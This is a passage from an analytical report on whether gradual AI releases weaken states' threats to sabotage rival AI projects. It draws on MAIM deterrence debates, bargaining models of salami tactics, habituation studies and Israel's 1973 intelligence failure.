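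Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects. They argue that talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would make miscalculation less likely. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. This is a fair defence of making the threat, but it does little to make the threat credible, because Beijing could feel fully justified in attacking an American data centre and still be too afraid of the consequences to do it.

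Sabotage may also be ineffective. Abecassis expects that developers could restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and resume training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has also seen tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis, in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players don't face the fear or domestic pressure of a real crisis.

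Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it were sabotaged. Suppose, as before, that a decisive lead is worth 40 units to the leader, but that sabotage now destroys only the project. Stopping is worth zero. If the project costs 10 units and sabotage is 70 percent likely, racing is still worth 2 units on average, since a 30 percent chance of gaining 40 units is worth 12. Stopping is the better choice only if sabotage is more than 75 percent likely.

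The rival could make its threat more severe by including targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks it would probably have to do so, because a delay looks small beside permanent dominance. Strategists call the threat to make an action fail *deterrence by denial*, and the threat to make the actor suffer for it *deterrence by punishment*. Punishment can do the leader enough harm to outweigh what it hopes to gain, but it is more likely than denial to start a war, so the leader has more reason to doubt that the rival would carry out the threat.

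Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply here than on escalation. They argue that the data centres for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects and might choose safer methods than a recursion. This defends the more modest claim that threats can slow and redirect a rival. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms are likely to make any deterrence regime temporary.

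It is also unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Delaney observes that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an AI-assisted first strike might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. He also distinguishes an advantage that lets a state win from one that lets it win with negligible losses. A state with only the first might decide that subduing China was not worth the risk to its own cities. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and thinks many of its benefits will take years to become real power. If he is right, no state will be able to gain total dominance in a single moment, and rivals will have less reason to threaten war.

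Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. They also expect analysts in Washington and Beijing to recognise the danger. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but wrote in early 2026 that neither country yet seemed to think in MAIM's terms. According to most reports he had seen, Chinese experts did not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They considered the competition gradual and thought applying AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

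Lonergan (2025), a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that it is harder to deter a state from developing advanced AI than from using it in particular ways. A government cannot easily make a clear threat to deter the development of a capability it cannot yet picture. If everyone believes the capability confers an enormous advantage, no available threat may be enough. Having the capability is also different from integrating it into an army. Lonergan adds that the actors to deter may be private companies, whose interests can differ from those of their governments. But she accepts that a state might influence its adversary by credibly threatening the adversary's data centres, energy supplies and access to chips, which is close to what MAIM proposes.

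### Has any state made such a threat?

MAIM was proposed before governments had declared such a threat. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicted that MAIM would become the default regime as nations recognized the possibility, and urged the United States to make its position clear. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

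By early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have threatened to attack or sabotage a rival's frontier AI development to stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead. Governments may have made such threats in private, or in documents that drew little attention.

Iran has come closest to making such a threat. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iranian drones hit three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards then published a list of American technology companies they considered legitimate targets, and threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre project in Abu Dhabi. In a CNN interview published on 29 November, Mohsen Rezaei threatened to strike American-owned AI data centres in the region if President Trump resumed military action,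 according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026).

Iran wanted to deter an attack on itself. It justified its threats by saying that American forces and intelligence services used the data centres' cloud services, and Rezaei stressed the economic damage he could cause. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* interprets his warning as an attempt to make renewed military action more damaging to the United States. The threat would not stop the United States from building the world's most powerful AI if it left Iran alone. The March attacks show that a state will strike data centres once a war has begun, but they are weaker evidence of whether China would start a war with a nuclear power by striking a data centre on American soil.

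The United States and China have exchanged milder threats over AI. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said performed at a world-class level. American officials accused Moonshot of *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose complaint was about intellectual property, warned that Chinese companies engaged in large-scale covert distillation could face financial sanctions or restrictions on American technology (The Express Tribune, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. A Chinese spokesperson promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests, but also called for more dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening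 sanctions against Chinese AI firms*.

China had used similar language in March, after reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI-powered reconnaissance of Chinese power grids with American companies. China Daily (2026) reported that Beijing vowed to take all necessary measures to protect its cybersecurity. That month China's defence ministry also warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a world like that of the *Terminator* films, according to The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). Both statements were objections to particular uses of AI, not threats to sabotage American AI development.

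The most explicit discussion of an attack came from *Superpowers and AGI*, published in September 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes his options for stopping China from reaching AGI first, including sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous last resort, missiles and bombs. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times condemned the idea in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* and worried that it could become part of official American policy. The newspaper did not threaten American data centres in return.

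The threat that gradual releases might weaken is therefore still hypothetical. An undeclared threat can deter if the leading state fears sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare for sabotage. For now, though, gradual releases are more likely to affect whether a government makes such a threat than whether others believe one it has already made.

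## Can small steps leave a rival with no moment to act?

A government that threatened to stop another country's AI project would need an occasion to carry out the threat, and salami tactics work by never providing one. The name dates to at least the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics*, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." Schelling later used the idea to explain how each superpower could wear away the other's sphere of influence.

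### Schelling's argument

Schelling argues that every commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate, and that usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. However firmly a country has promised to defend a border, it is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. An opponent can exploit this by probing, for example by stopping a convoy or flying over the border. If it meets resistance, it says the incident was an accident. If nobody objects, it has a precedent and does the same again on a larger scale.

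Probing works best when no sharp line separates minor trespasses from major ones. The intruder can then start with a step too small to provoke a reaction and escalate gradually, so that no single step is enough to trigger one.

Letting a step pass also changes how the opponent will understand a later response. Schelling imagines that the United States lets the Soviet Union take California, then attacks in full force when the Soviets try to take Texas. The Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas by giving up California. A government that tolerated nine advances in AI and attacked over the tenth would create the same confusion, and the leading state might respond as if the attack were unprovoked.

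Schelling didn't think salami tactics always worked. The Soviets tried them in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that the United States would tolerate only so much. He also thought the Korean War might have begun as a low-level incident that its planners hoped would be too minor to provoke an American response. Both cases suggest that salami tactics can fail very badly.

### Two versions for AI

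In Abecassis's version, the steps are small because AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly. Suppose the red line is fully automated research, and AI systems do 60 percent of a laboratory's research work this year, 70 percent next year and 80 percent the year after. No single increase looks like the moment to attack, and even the laboratory may struggle to determine the true percentage.

In Delaney's version, a government deliberately keeps the steps small by expanding its computing capacity and training runs slowly. He also points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which the country that arrives a week early automatically wins. The gap between the two countries can widen without any event to mark it.

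Computing capacity is physical, so a foreign intelligence service can at least try to count it, while the speed-up inside a laboratory is much harder to observe. Abecassis would therefore move the red line to something states can monitor earlier, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. This line is easier to watch, but Delaney's problem returns because computing power can also grow in small steps.

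### Why slow changes in power can be easier to survive

According to research on bargaining between states, slow change leaves room for a deal that a sudden change would rule out. This is a more favourable view of small steps than the idea of salami tactics, which sound like a trap for the rival.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there is always a peaceful settlement both would prefer. One obstacle is that a state cannot guarantee its future behavior. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep its word once it is strong. Its opponent knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

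Powell turns this into a condition for war. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. In the AI case, state 1 is the leader and state 2 is the rival. In each period they divide a benefit worth 1. The other symbols are:

- δ, the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a δ close to 1.
- B, the present value of all current and future benefits, equal to 1/(1 − δ).
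- M₁(t) and M₂(t), the payoffs that states 1 and 2 can each secure by fighting at time t.

To keep the peace, state 1 must offer state 2 at least M₂(t). The most it can hand over now is the whole of the current benefit, which is 1. It can also promise future benefits, but only those left over after it takes what it could win by fighting in the next period. That makes its best credible offer 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the offer is smaller than M₂(t), state 2 fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

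δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much power shifts towards state 1 in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains to share after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the surplus.

If state 1's chance of winning a war rises only once, by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the condition for war between very patient states simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, Δ must be greater than 0.25. A sudden rise of 40 percentage points in state 1's chance of victory would therefore cause a war, but a rise of 4 points would not.

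In this model, a slow shift is peaceful because the rising state can concede enough at each stage to keep the declining state from fighting. It makes these concessions only because the declining state could fight, so a rival that accepts a series of them still has a credible threat. For AI, the concession might be a share of the benefits, and Abecassis suggests that deterrence research should consider credible offers of this kind alongside threats.

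However, *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. Powell's simple case helps explain why. Suppose the leader's chance of victory rises by 4 points in each of ten periods. No single rise satisfies the simple condition, but very patient states care much more about the permanent outcome than about ten periods of transition, so they look at the total rise of 40 points. Since 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is greater than 0.2, the rival would prefer to fight at some point rather than let the whole shift happen.

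Powell describes another way a long, slow contest can end in war. A state may be able to deter its opponent indefinitely but find the cost unbearable. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the permanent expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A country that had to match every advance in AI for decades could come to see its position the same way.

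### When giving way is the rational choice

Salami tactics can also succeed against a government that foresees every step. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that share a territory, where the more of it a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. In each round, one state proposes a new border, and the other accepts it or fights. Although both understand the whole game, they never fight, provided that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of victory. The weaker side gives up territory little by little, in some cases until it ceases to exist.

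It does so because the state making the demands always chooses a slice that the other is just willing to give up. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the size of each slice is

c₂(1 − δ)²

where c₂ is the cost of war to the state that is losing ground. With a δ of 0.9, owning all the territory forever is worth 10 units. If war costs 2 units, each slice is 2 percent of the territory, and a state that began with half of it disappears after 25 rounds. A more patient state gives up less at a time. If δ is 0.95 and war still costs 2 units, each slice is only 0.5 percent.

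A state in this position accepts a slice because it can then enjoy its remaining territory for another round and postpone the losses of a war, not because it is inattentive or weak-willed. It would fight if its opponent demanded any more, so its threat still limits the size of each slice.

How far the slicing goes depends on how much strength each slice adds. Fearon finds that if extra territory barely changes the odds of victory, the states usually settle into a stable balance. If it changes them a lot, the larger state eventually takes nearly all of the smaller one's territory. AI could resemble the second case if intelligence recursion meant that each gain led to further gains, or the first if competitors quickly copied each advance.

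The result also depends on whether the steps can be made small enough. Fearon shows that if territory can be ceded only in indivisible pieces, a sufficiently patient state may fight rather than give up even one. The same can happen if control of a mountain pass or a river suddenly improves one side's military position. Powell argues that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump in one side's chance of winning must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. That is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

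A release schedule may therefore achieve little. A company can divide one advance into ten public launches, but if the advance gives its government a sudden military advantage, the shift in power is just as large as it would be with one launch. More gradual releases would make the shift look smaller only to a rival that judged the company by its products.

Fearon and Powell set this difficulty aside by assuming that each side knows how strong the other is. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining*, a more recent model of salami tactics, drops the assumption that each side can observe exactly what the other takes. It finds that deterrence may be impossible if the responding side's evidence is private, but is more likely to work if the side taking more can see that evidence too. Public releases might therefore help a rival in one respect. When a company launches a powerful model, its government knows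 that foreign governments have seen it, but it may not know what their spies have found inside the laboratory.

### Ten releases and one decision

In this invented example, much depends on how a rival counts its losses. The rival starts with a stake of 100 points. The leader makes ten releases, and the rival loses 4 points with each one. The releases stand for the gains in power behind them, since a launch by itself may do a rival no harm. The rival can act at any time by giving up 20 points. Acting stops further releases but doesn't recover the points already lost to earlier ones.

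A rival that weighs one release at a time does nothing, because it would lose 4 points from the release and 20 from acting. After ten releases, it has 60 points. If it had acted before the first release, it would have finished with 80.

A rival that foresees all ten releases acts at once, because acting loses it 20 points but saves it 40. The amount it can save shrinks with each release. After four releases it can still save 24 points. After five it can save only 20, the same amount it would lose by acting, so from then on it has nothing to gain. A government that notices the danger only halfway through may correctly conclude that it is too late to act.

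Real governments do not know how long a series will last. Let q be the probability the rival assigns to all the remaining releases happening, and suppose that otherwise the series stops immediately. If the rival must act now or never, it acts only if q times the remaining loss exceeds 20. The table shows how high q must be at each stage. Its last column covers an action that also restores everything the rival has already lost.

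| Releases so far | Points lost | Points still at risk | Acts if action only freezes the position | Acts if action also reverses past losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | q above 0.50 | q above 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 36 | q above 0.56 | q above 0.44 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | q above 0.63 | q above 0.38 |
| 3 | 12 | 28 | q above 0.71 | q above 0.29 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | q above 0.83 | q above 0.17 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | Never | q above 0 |

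Suppose the rival's q starts at 0.4 and the first three releases raise it to 0.6. The rival is now more worried, but the level of worry at which it would act has risen faster, from 0.50 to 0.71, so it still does not act. Its inaction therefore doesn't prove habituation, because from the outside a government that is growing more worried can look the same as one that has stopped paying attention.

Waiting for better information may also be sensible. Suppose q is 0.6 at the start and the rival expects the first release to reveal whether the other nine will follow. If the rival acts immediately, it loses 20 points. If it waits, it loses nothing when the series stops and 24 points when the series continues (4 from the first release and 20 from then acting). The average loss from waiting is 14.4 points, so waiting is better. But the evidence may come in slowly, and by the time the rival is sure,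 there may be too little left to save by acting.

British policy in the 1930s, which Powell discusses for a different purpose, resembles this problem. Britain's inaction when Germany annexed Austria was a poor guide to what it would eventually do. Shortly after the annexation, Alexander Cadogan, the top official at the Foreign Office, accepted that absorbing Austria and the Sudeten Germans "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards," but he did not think this was necessarily so. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war over Poland later that year.

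### If the rival could win back what it has lost

A war that defeated Germany could also undo Germany's earlier gains. The result of the example reverses when action restores past losses, because each release then gives the rival more to recover. A long series of small steps would therefore make an attack more likely. A rival whose q stayed at 0.4 would act after the second release, because it would then recover 8 points and expect to save another 12.8, together slightly more than the 20 it would lose by acting.

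For the rival whose q has reached 0.6 after three releases, acting would be justified even if it recovered only slightly more than a quarter of the rival's past losses.

It is doubtful that sabotaging an AI project could do this. Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay the project, which would leave the rival worse off than the frozen position in the example. If sabotage prevented only half of the remaining losses, even a rival that foresaw all ten releases would gain nothing by acting at the start, since it would lose 20 points by acting and save 20. More destructive attacks could set the leader back further. Delaney mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could delay AI development by years by destroying electronics across a continent. But the rival would lose far more than 20 points if such an attack led to nuclear war, and in the example no action is worth taking if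 the rival loses more than 40 points by it.

A rival that wants to recover its losses also has to explain a harder demand. Schelling contrasts deterrence with *compellence*, a threat meant to make an opponent do something. "Stop where you are" is simple, he writes, but "Go back" raises the question of how far. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent will keep putting off compliance. China could tell the United States to stop training larger models, but it would struggle to say which existing models the United States should give up, or to check that no copies remained.

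A less drastic way for the rival to recover lost ground is to catch up. Stealing the leader's models would help, though Delaney notes that China's smaller supply of computing power could prevent it from making full use of them. If catching up is easy, past losses are temporary and the rival has little reason to attack. It would then stay calm because it is confident in its own programme, not because it is habituated or trapped.

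### Judging the total instead of the step

The simplest version of the salami argument assumes the rival weighs each step separately against the drawbacks of responding. A government can avoid this mistake by adding the steps together, as the rival that foresees all ten releases does. One practical way is to set a limit in advance on a quantity that accumulates, such as the computing power in a country's largest data centres. This answers Delaney's version well, because slow growth eventually reaches a fixed limit even if the trend has no visible break.

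It is less helpful against Abecassis's version. A limit on how much AI speeds up research would be hard to enforce from abroad, because outsiders would have to know how productive the laboratory would be without AI. A numerical limit can also seem arbitrary. In Schelling's example of an invasion of the United States, the Mississippi is a slightly more plausible place to make a stand than any other line nearby, because everyone can see that it is different. No such visible difference separates a limit of one million advanced chips from a limit of 1.1 million, so the leader may doubt that the rival would fight over the extra chips.

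Adding up the losses also doesn't help a rival that has passed the halfway point in the example, if its action can only freeze the position. Nor does it help in Fearon's model, where the leader chooses the slices so that the whole series, after discounting, is no worse for the rival than a war, and a rival that counts correctly still gives way.

### Answering early and cheaply

In another version, the rival understands the danger, but every available response would hurt it more than the next release would. Smaller responses would solve this. If the rival could give up 3 points to cancel a release that would make it lose 4, it would be one point better off each time, so even a government that looked only one step ahead would act.

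Delaney argues, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, that early responses, low on the escalation ladder, could also communicate the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even if all other communication failed, the leader would learn from the first attacks that it had crossed a line. This is a strong reply to the claim that a rival must announce a precise red line in advance. An early response would also correct a leader that had mistaken years of inaction for indifference.

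The leader could easily misread the message, however. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the attacker, because the risk to the project is the same. That may be true, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to tell the leader which government objects and to what. If a training run fails mysteriously, the company may blame its own software. A government that wants to send a message must give up some of the secrecy that made the response less risky.

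A small response can also suggest that nothing larger will follow. Schelling thinks the other side in Korea may have misjudged the first American responses in this way, before the United States sent ground troops. If China answered each new American model with a minor cyberattack, the United States might come to accept such attacks as routine. To prevent this, China would have to strengthen its responses as American AI advanced, and it could no longer carry out the later ones at little risk or expense.

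### Leaving the line unclear

The case for ambiguous threats rests largely on comparisons with other fields. Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone near NATO territory must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the United States might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems eager to find out how severe the attack would have to be. They also note that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

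These comparisons are only partly convincing. Both sides can recognise an aircraft entering foreign airspace or a power grid going dark, even if they disagree about how serious it is. A slightly better AI model may not be recognisable in this way. Vague laws work partly because courts decide what the words mean, and no court has comparable authority over the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits. They say a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, because the term is too empty.

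Schelling thinks uncertainty can favour the defender for a different reason. A country that cannot mark its limits clearly may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, which he compares to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". The intruder cannot be sure that any step is safe, however small, so dividing its advance into smaller steps only makes it take the risk more often.

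The risk can add up quickly. If the leader believes there is a 6 percent chance that the rival will respond to each release, the chance of at least one response over ten releases is about 46 percent. In the report's first example, the threat of sabotage deterred the leader if the chance of a response was above 40 percent, so a 6 percent risk per release would be enough to deter that leader from starting.

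But the leader, like the rival, considers the releases still to come. Once two releases have passed safely, only eight remain, and the chance of a response to at least one of them is about 39 percent. The threat no longer deters, even though the leader's opinion of the rival has not changed. An ambiguous threat must become more frightening as the series continues to remain effective, but after several releases without a response, the leader may come to expect less danger from the next one.

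## Do people and governments get used to gradual change?

Salami tactics can work even against a rival that is paying close attention, whereas habituation makes the rival less attentive. Researchers have tested whether ordinary people get used to gradual change in this way, often using evidence about the climate. In a famous case, Israel's government may have become used to years of Egyptian military exercises and threats before Egypt attacked in 1973.

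### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how soon Americans stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week among 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They then compared places with different recent temperatures. If people adjust, a very cold week should draw fewer comments where the past few years were also cold than where the cold is new.

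People commented more on the weather when a cold week was colder than the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. But the extra comments disappeared in counties that had had more than five such years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years counted most. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate was less precise and depended on looking only at humid weeks.

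People might have stopped commenting because they had learned to cope. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. After five to ten years, unusual temperatures still made people's posts more negative, and the harm had not shrunk, even though people had long since stopped finding the weather worth mentioning.

This is good evidence of habituation in a large population, but the posts cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing counties rather than following the same people. Posting about the weather is also a much weaker response than demanding a policy or paying for one. Moore and colleagues add that storms, droughts, fires and floods may be harder to get used to than changes in average temperature.

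AI also changes faster than the climate. Suppose people judge each new model against the models of four years earlier, and some measure of capability rises by 10 points a year. Every new model will then be 40 points above what they consider normal, however long the trend lasts. They will still be impressed, but no more so in the tenth year than in the fifth, even though capability will have risen by another 50 points.

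With slow warming, the same gap is so small that ordinary variation between years can hide it. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to high-emissions projections for the rest of the century and found that 26 percent of years would still seem cooler than expected. Four years of AI progress is much harder to miss. However, the example uses a time lag estimated for weather, and people may adjust to software far more quickly.

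### Slow trends and apparent breaks

The way a trend is presented affects how serious people think it is. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs so the trends were equally strong.

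People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The difference is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, and even the second group still saw a considerable impact. The researchers found the effect again in a second sample of 440 people and in an experiment with real data on lakes and temperatures. The final version of the paper, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

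A further experiment with 398 people suggests why this happens. Liu and colleagues asked them whether the pattern in a graph had suddenly changed at any point. The researchers had generated both kinds of graph with a constant rate of change, yet 73 percent of those who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

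The participants saw the whole trend at once, so the experiments did not test whether repeated exposure dulls a reaction. They are relevant to another part of the claim about gradual release, that steady progress is less alarming than sudden jumps. A foreign official who follows a slowly rising test score may be calmer than one who asks each year whether AI can yet carry out a particular attack on its own. The second official may also see a sudden leap where there was none and overreact.

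### When dangerous cases become rarer or more common

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have rejected, which at first seems to contradict habituation.

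The same thing happened with 48 students who judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they had thought harmless. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers warned students about the change and when they offered $10 to the most consistent ones. If officials behaved like this, a long period without alarming AI news might make them more suspicious of an ordinary release.

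But the effect also runs in reverse. In another experiment with 22 students, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6 percent to 50 percent for some of them, and those students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. The coefficient in their statistical model was about two-thirds as large as in the first experiment, though neither is precise with so few students. This looks more like habituation. As powerful models become common, officials may need to see a more extreme one before they call it dangerous.

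Officials' idea of what counts as dangerous AI may narrow or widen, depending on what they look for. If they watch for powerful models, they see more of them every year, and their idea of "dangerous" may narrow. If they watch for actual attacks or accidents and find few, they may start counting minor incidents.

Levari and colleagues also tested whether the speed of the change mattered. In an experiment with 37 students, they made blue dots rare gradually for some and abruptly for others. Both groups changed their judgement by about the same amount. If officials judge threats in a similar way, a rival could get used to one large advance as thoroughly as to ten small ones, once it had seen enough models at the new level. That would count against the claim that gradual release in particular weakens threats, although the experiment could have missed a small difference between the groups.

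Trained observers may not behave like the students who judged dots. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of people reading X-rays, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, as Levari's results would suggest, but experts were less willing. The experts were still better than the novices at telling broken hips from healthy ones, regardless of how common fractures were.

Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can push judgement in either direction, depending on whether observers learn after each answer if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a statistical review of 62 results, found that observers usually shift towards missing rare targets, and that feedback makes this shift larger. Intelligence analysts get rough feedback each time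 a warning comes to nothing, which could make them less likely to issue the next one. But most of the experiments in the review used targets that appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time, whereas a decisive advance in AI might happen only once.

### Egypt's exercises and the war of October 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. It kept only a small standing army on the front lines and relied on reserves, which it planned to call up when its intelligence service warned of an attack. A false warning was expensive and disruptive because it meant calling up reserves who were not needed.

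Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, threatened war in 1971, which he called the year of decision, and made further threats in 1972, but he did not attack in either year. By 1973, Israeli intelligence had come to see him as "a case of crying wolf," according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*.

In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs of an attack and put its forces on a costly alert. Military intelligence had judged war unlikely and looked right when none came, although the alert itself may have discouraged an attack.

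Egypt began another large exercise along the Suez Canal on 1 October. According to HistoryNet, its movements looked little different from those of its annual autumn exercises. Syria's build-up was much easier to measure. It had 850 tanks near the Golan Heights, up from 250 during the spring alert, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. Arieh Shalev, the head of research in Israeli military intelligence, explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, again judged the risk of war to be low, and reminded the prime minister, Golda Meir, that his service had been right in May.

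Early on 6 October, a highly reliable agent warned that war would begin later that day. The Israelis expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m., according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. Israel recovered and won militarily after 19 days of fighting, but lost more than 2,600 soldiers.

Ignoring a familiar military exercise can be reasonable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war this autumn at 5 percent and assumes that Egypt would certainly mass troops before attacking. If Egypt also masses troops in nine out of ten peaceful autumns, seeing them should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 5.5 percent. But if the deployment has a feature that would certainly appear before an attack and appears in only one out of ten peaceful autumns, the estimate should rise to about 34 percent.

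An analyst therefore has to ask whether an event is really the same as earlier ones. RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, argues that Israel could have predicted the war if it had asked this about the Egyptian exercises. Similarly, a government watching AI releases can reasonably ignore a new model if it has checked that the model is only a slightly better chatbot.

### Was habituation the main cause?

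Repetition plays a smaller part in many explanations of Israel's failure. The best known is that military intelligence relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the conception": Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could offset the Israeli air force, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was based on good information, but in 1972 Sadat had decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. An analyst who believed the theory could have dismissed the October build-up even if he had never seen one before.

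The theory also had roots outside military analysis. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) examines a speech in which the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, explained the Arabs' weakness in international, historical, social and even psychological terms. Political leaders widely shared these views, and their confidence came from this view of Arab society as well as from the number of Egyptian exercises.

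*Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, which draws heavily on Israel's official inquiry, examines the psychological and organisational reasons why Israel misread Arab intentions in 1973 despite having ample and accurate information. On the day before the attack, five of the six senior military analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who depended on their service did not know this. The failure was organisational, because the analysts' superiors passed on an assessment that hid their alarm, and the analysts themselves had not become indifferent.

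Egypt also wanted Israel to relax, and its deception is the closest thing in this case to a deliberate campaign of habituation. *Strategic Deception in 1973 War* reports that historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Some think it was highly skilled and helped Egypt achieve its early aims, while others think it played a minor role in Egypt's plan. The lack of archival sources makes the dispute hard to settle.

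Repetition probably did harm by making a mistaken theory look reliable. Each threat or exercise that ended peacefully seemed to confirm that Egypt was not ready, and the spring alert gave military intelligence a success to cite in October. The theory, in turn, made the exercises harder to question. One case cannot show whether the theory or the repetition mattered more, and Israel might have been surprised even if one of them had been absent.

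The comparison with AI is also imperfect because Israel had mobilised for a costly false alarm only months before the war, and its leaders had reason to avoid another. Foreign governments may have become used to AI releases after watching many of them, but none is publicly known to have mobilised against a model and then found it harmless.

### What sensitisation would look like

After the war, Israeli intelligence became more wary. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to begin making peace, its analysts thought his visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, said in 2013 that the trauma had kept the service over-focused on warnings of war for several decades. The war changed the service's behaviour far more than years of harmless exercises had.

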